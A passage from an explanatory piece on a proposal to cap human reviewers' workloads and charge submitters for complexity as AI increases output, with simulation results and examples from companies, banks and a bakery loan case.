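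The full proposal has been tested only in a simulation, with assumed values for growth and the effect of the charges. In the simulation, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. It usually gave no advantage if people learned to get around the score within about six years.

A company could adapt the idea by giving each team a fixed amount of senior colleagues' review time, such as ten hours a week. If AI doubles the number of changes a team produces, the team has to submit simpler ones, combine them or decide which ones matter. The Amazon sign-off, as reported, would have let junior engineers create work for senior ones without giving up anything themselves. Unlike an open crowd of strangers, however, a company's staff have managers who can tell a team to submit less. Charging for length could also do harm in a bank, where a loan officer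 might leave out what he saw at the bakery to save space.

In Naito's design, the institution sets the limit on reviewers' workloads. It would compare their past workloads with their error rates and keep the load below the point where errors start to rise. It would check for drift by planting known errors and by comparing the score with how long reviews take. Every case is reviewed, so the reviewer still answers for each decision. Cases above the limit wait, and the institution has to answer for the delay. The bakery's owner, for example, could lose the shop to another renter while waiting for a careful review.
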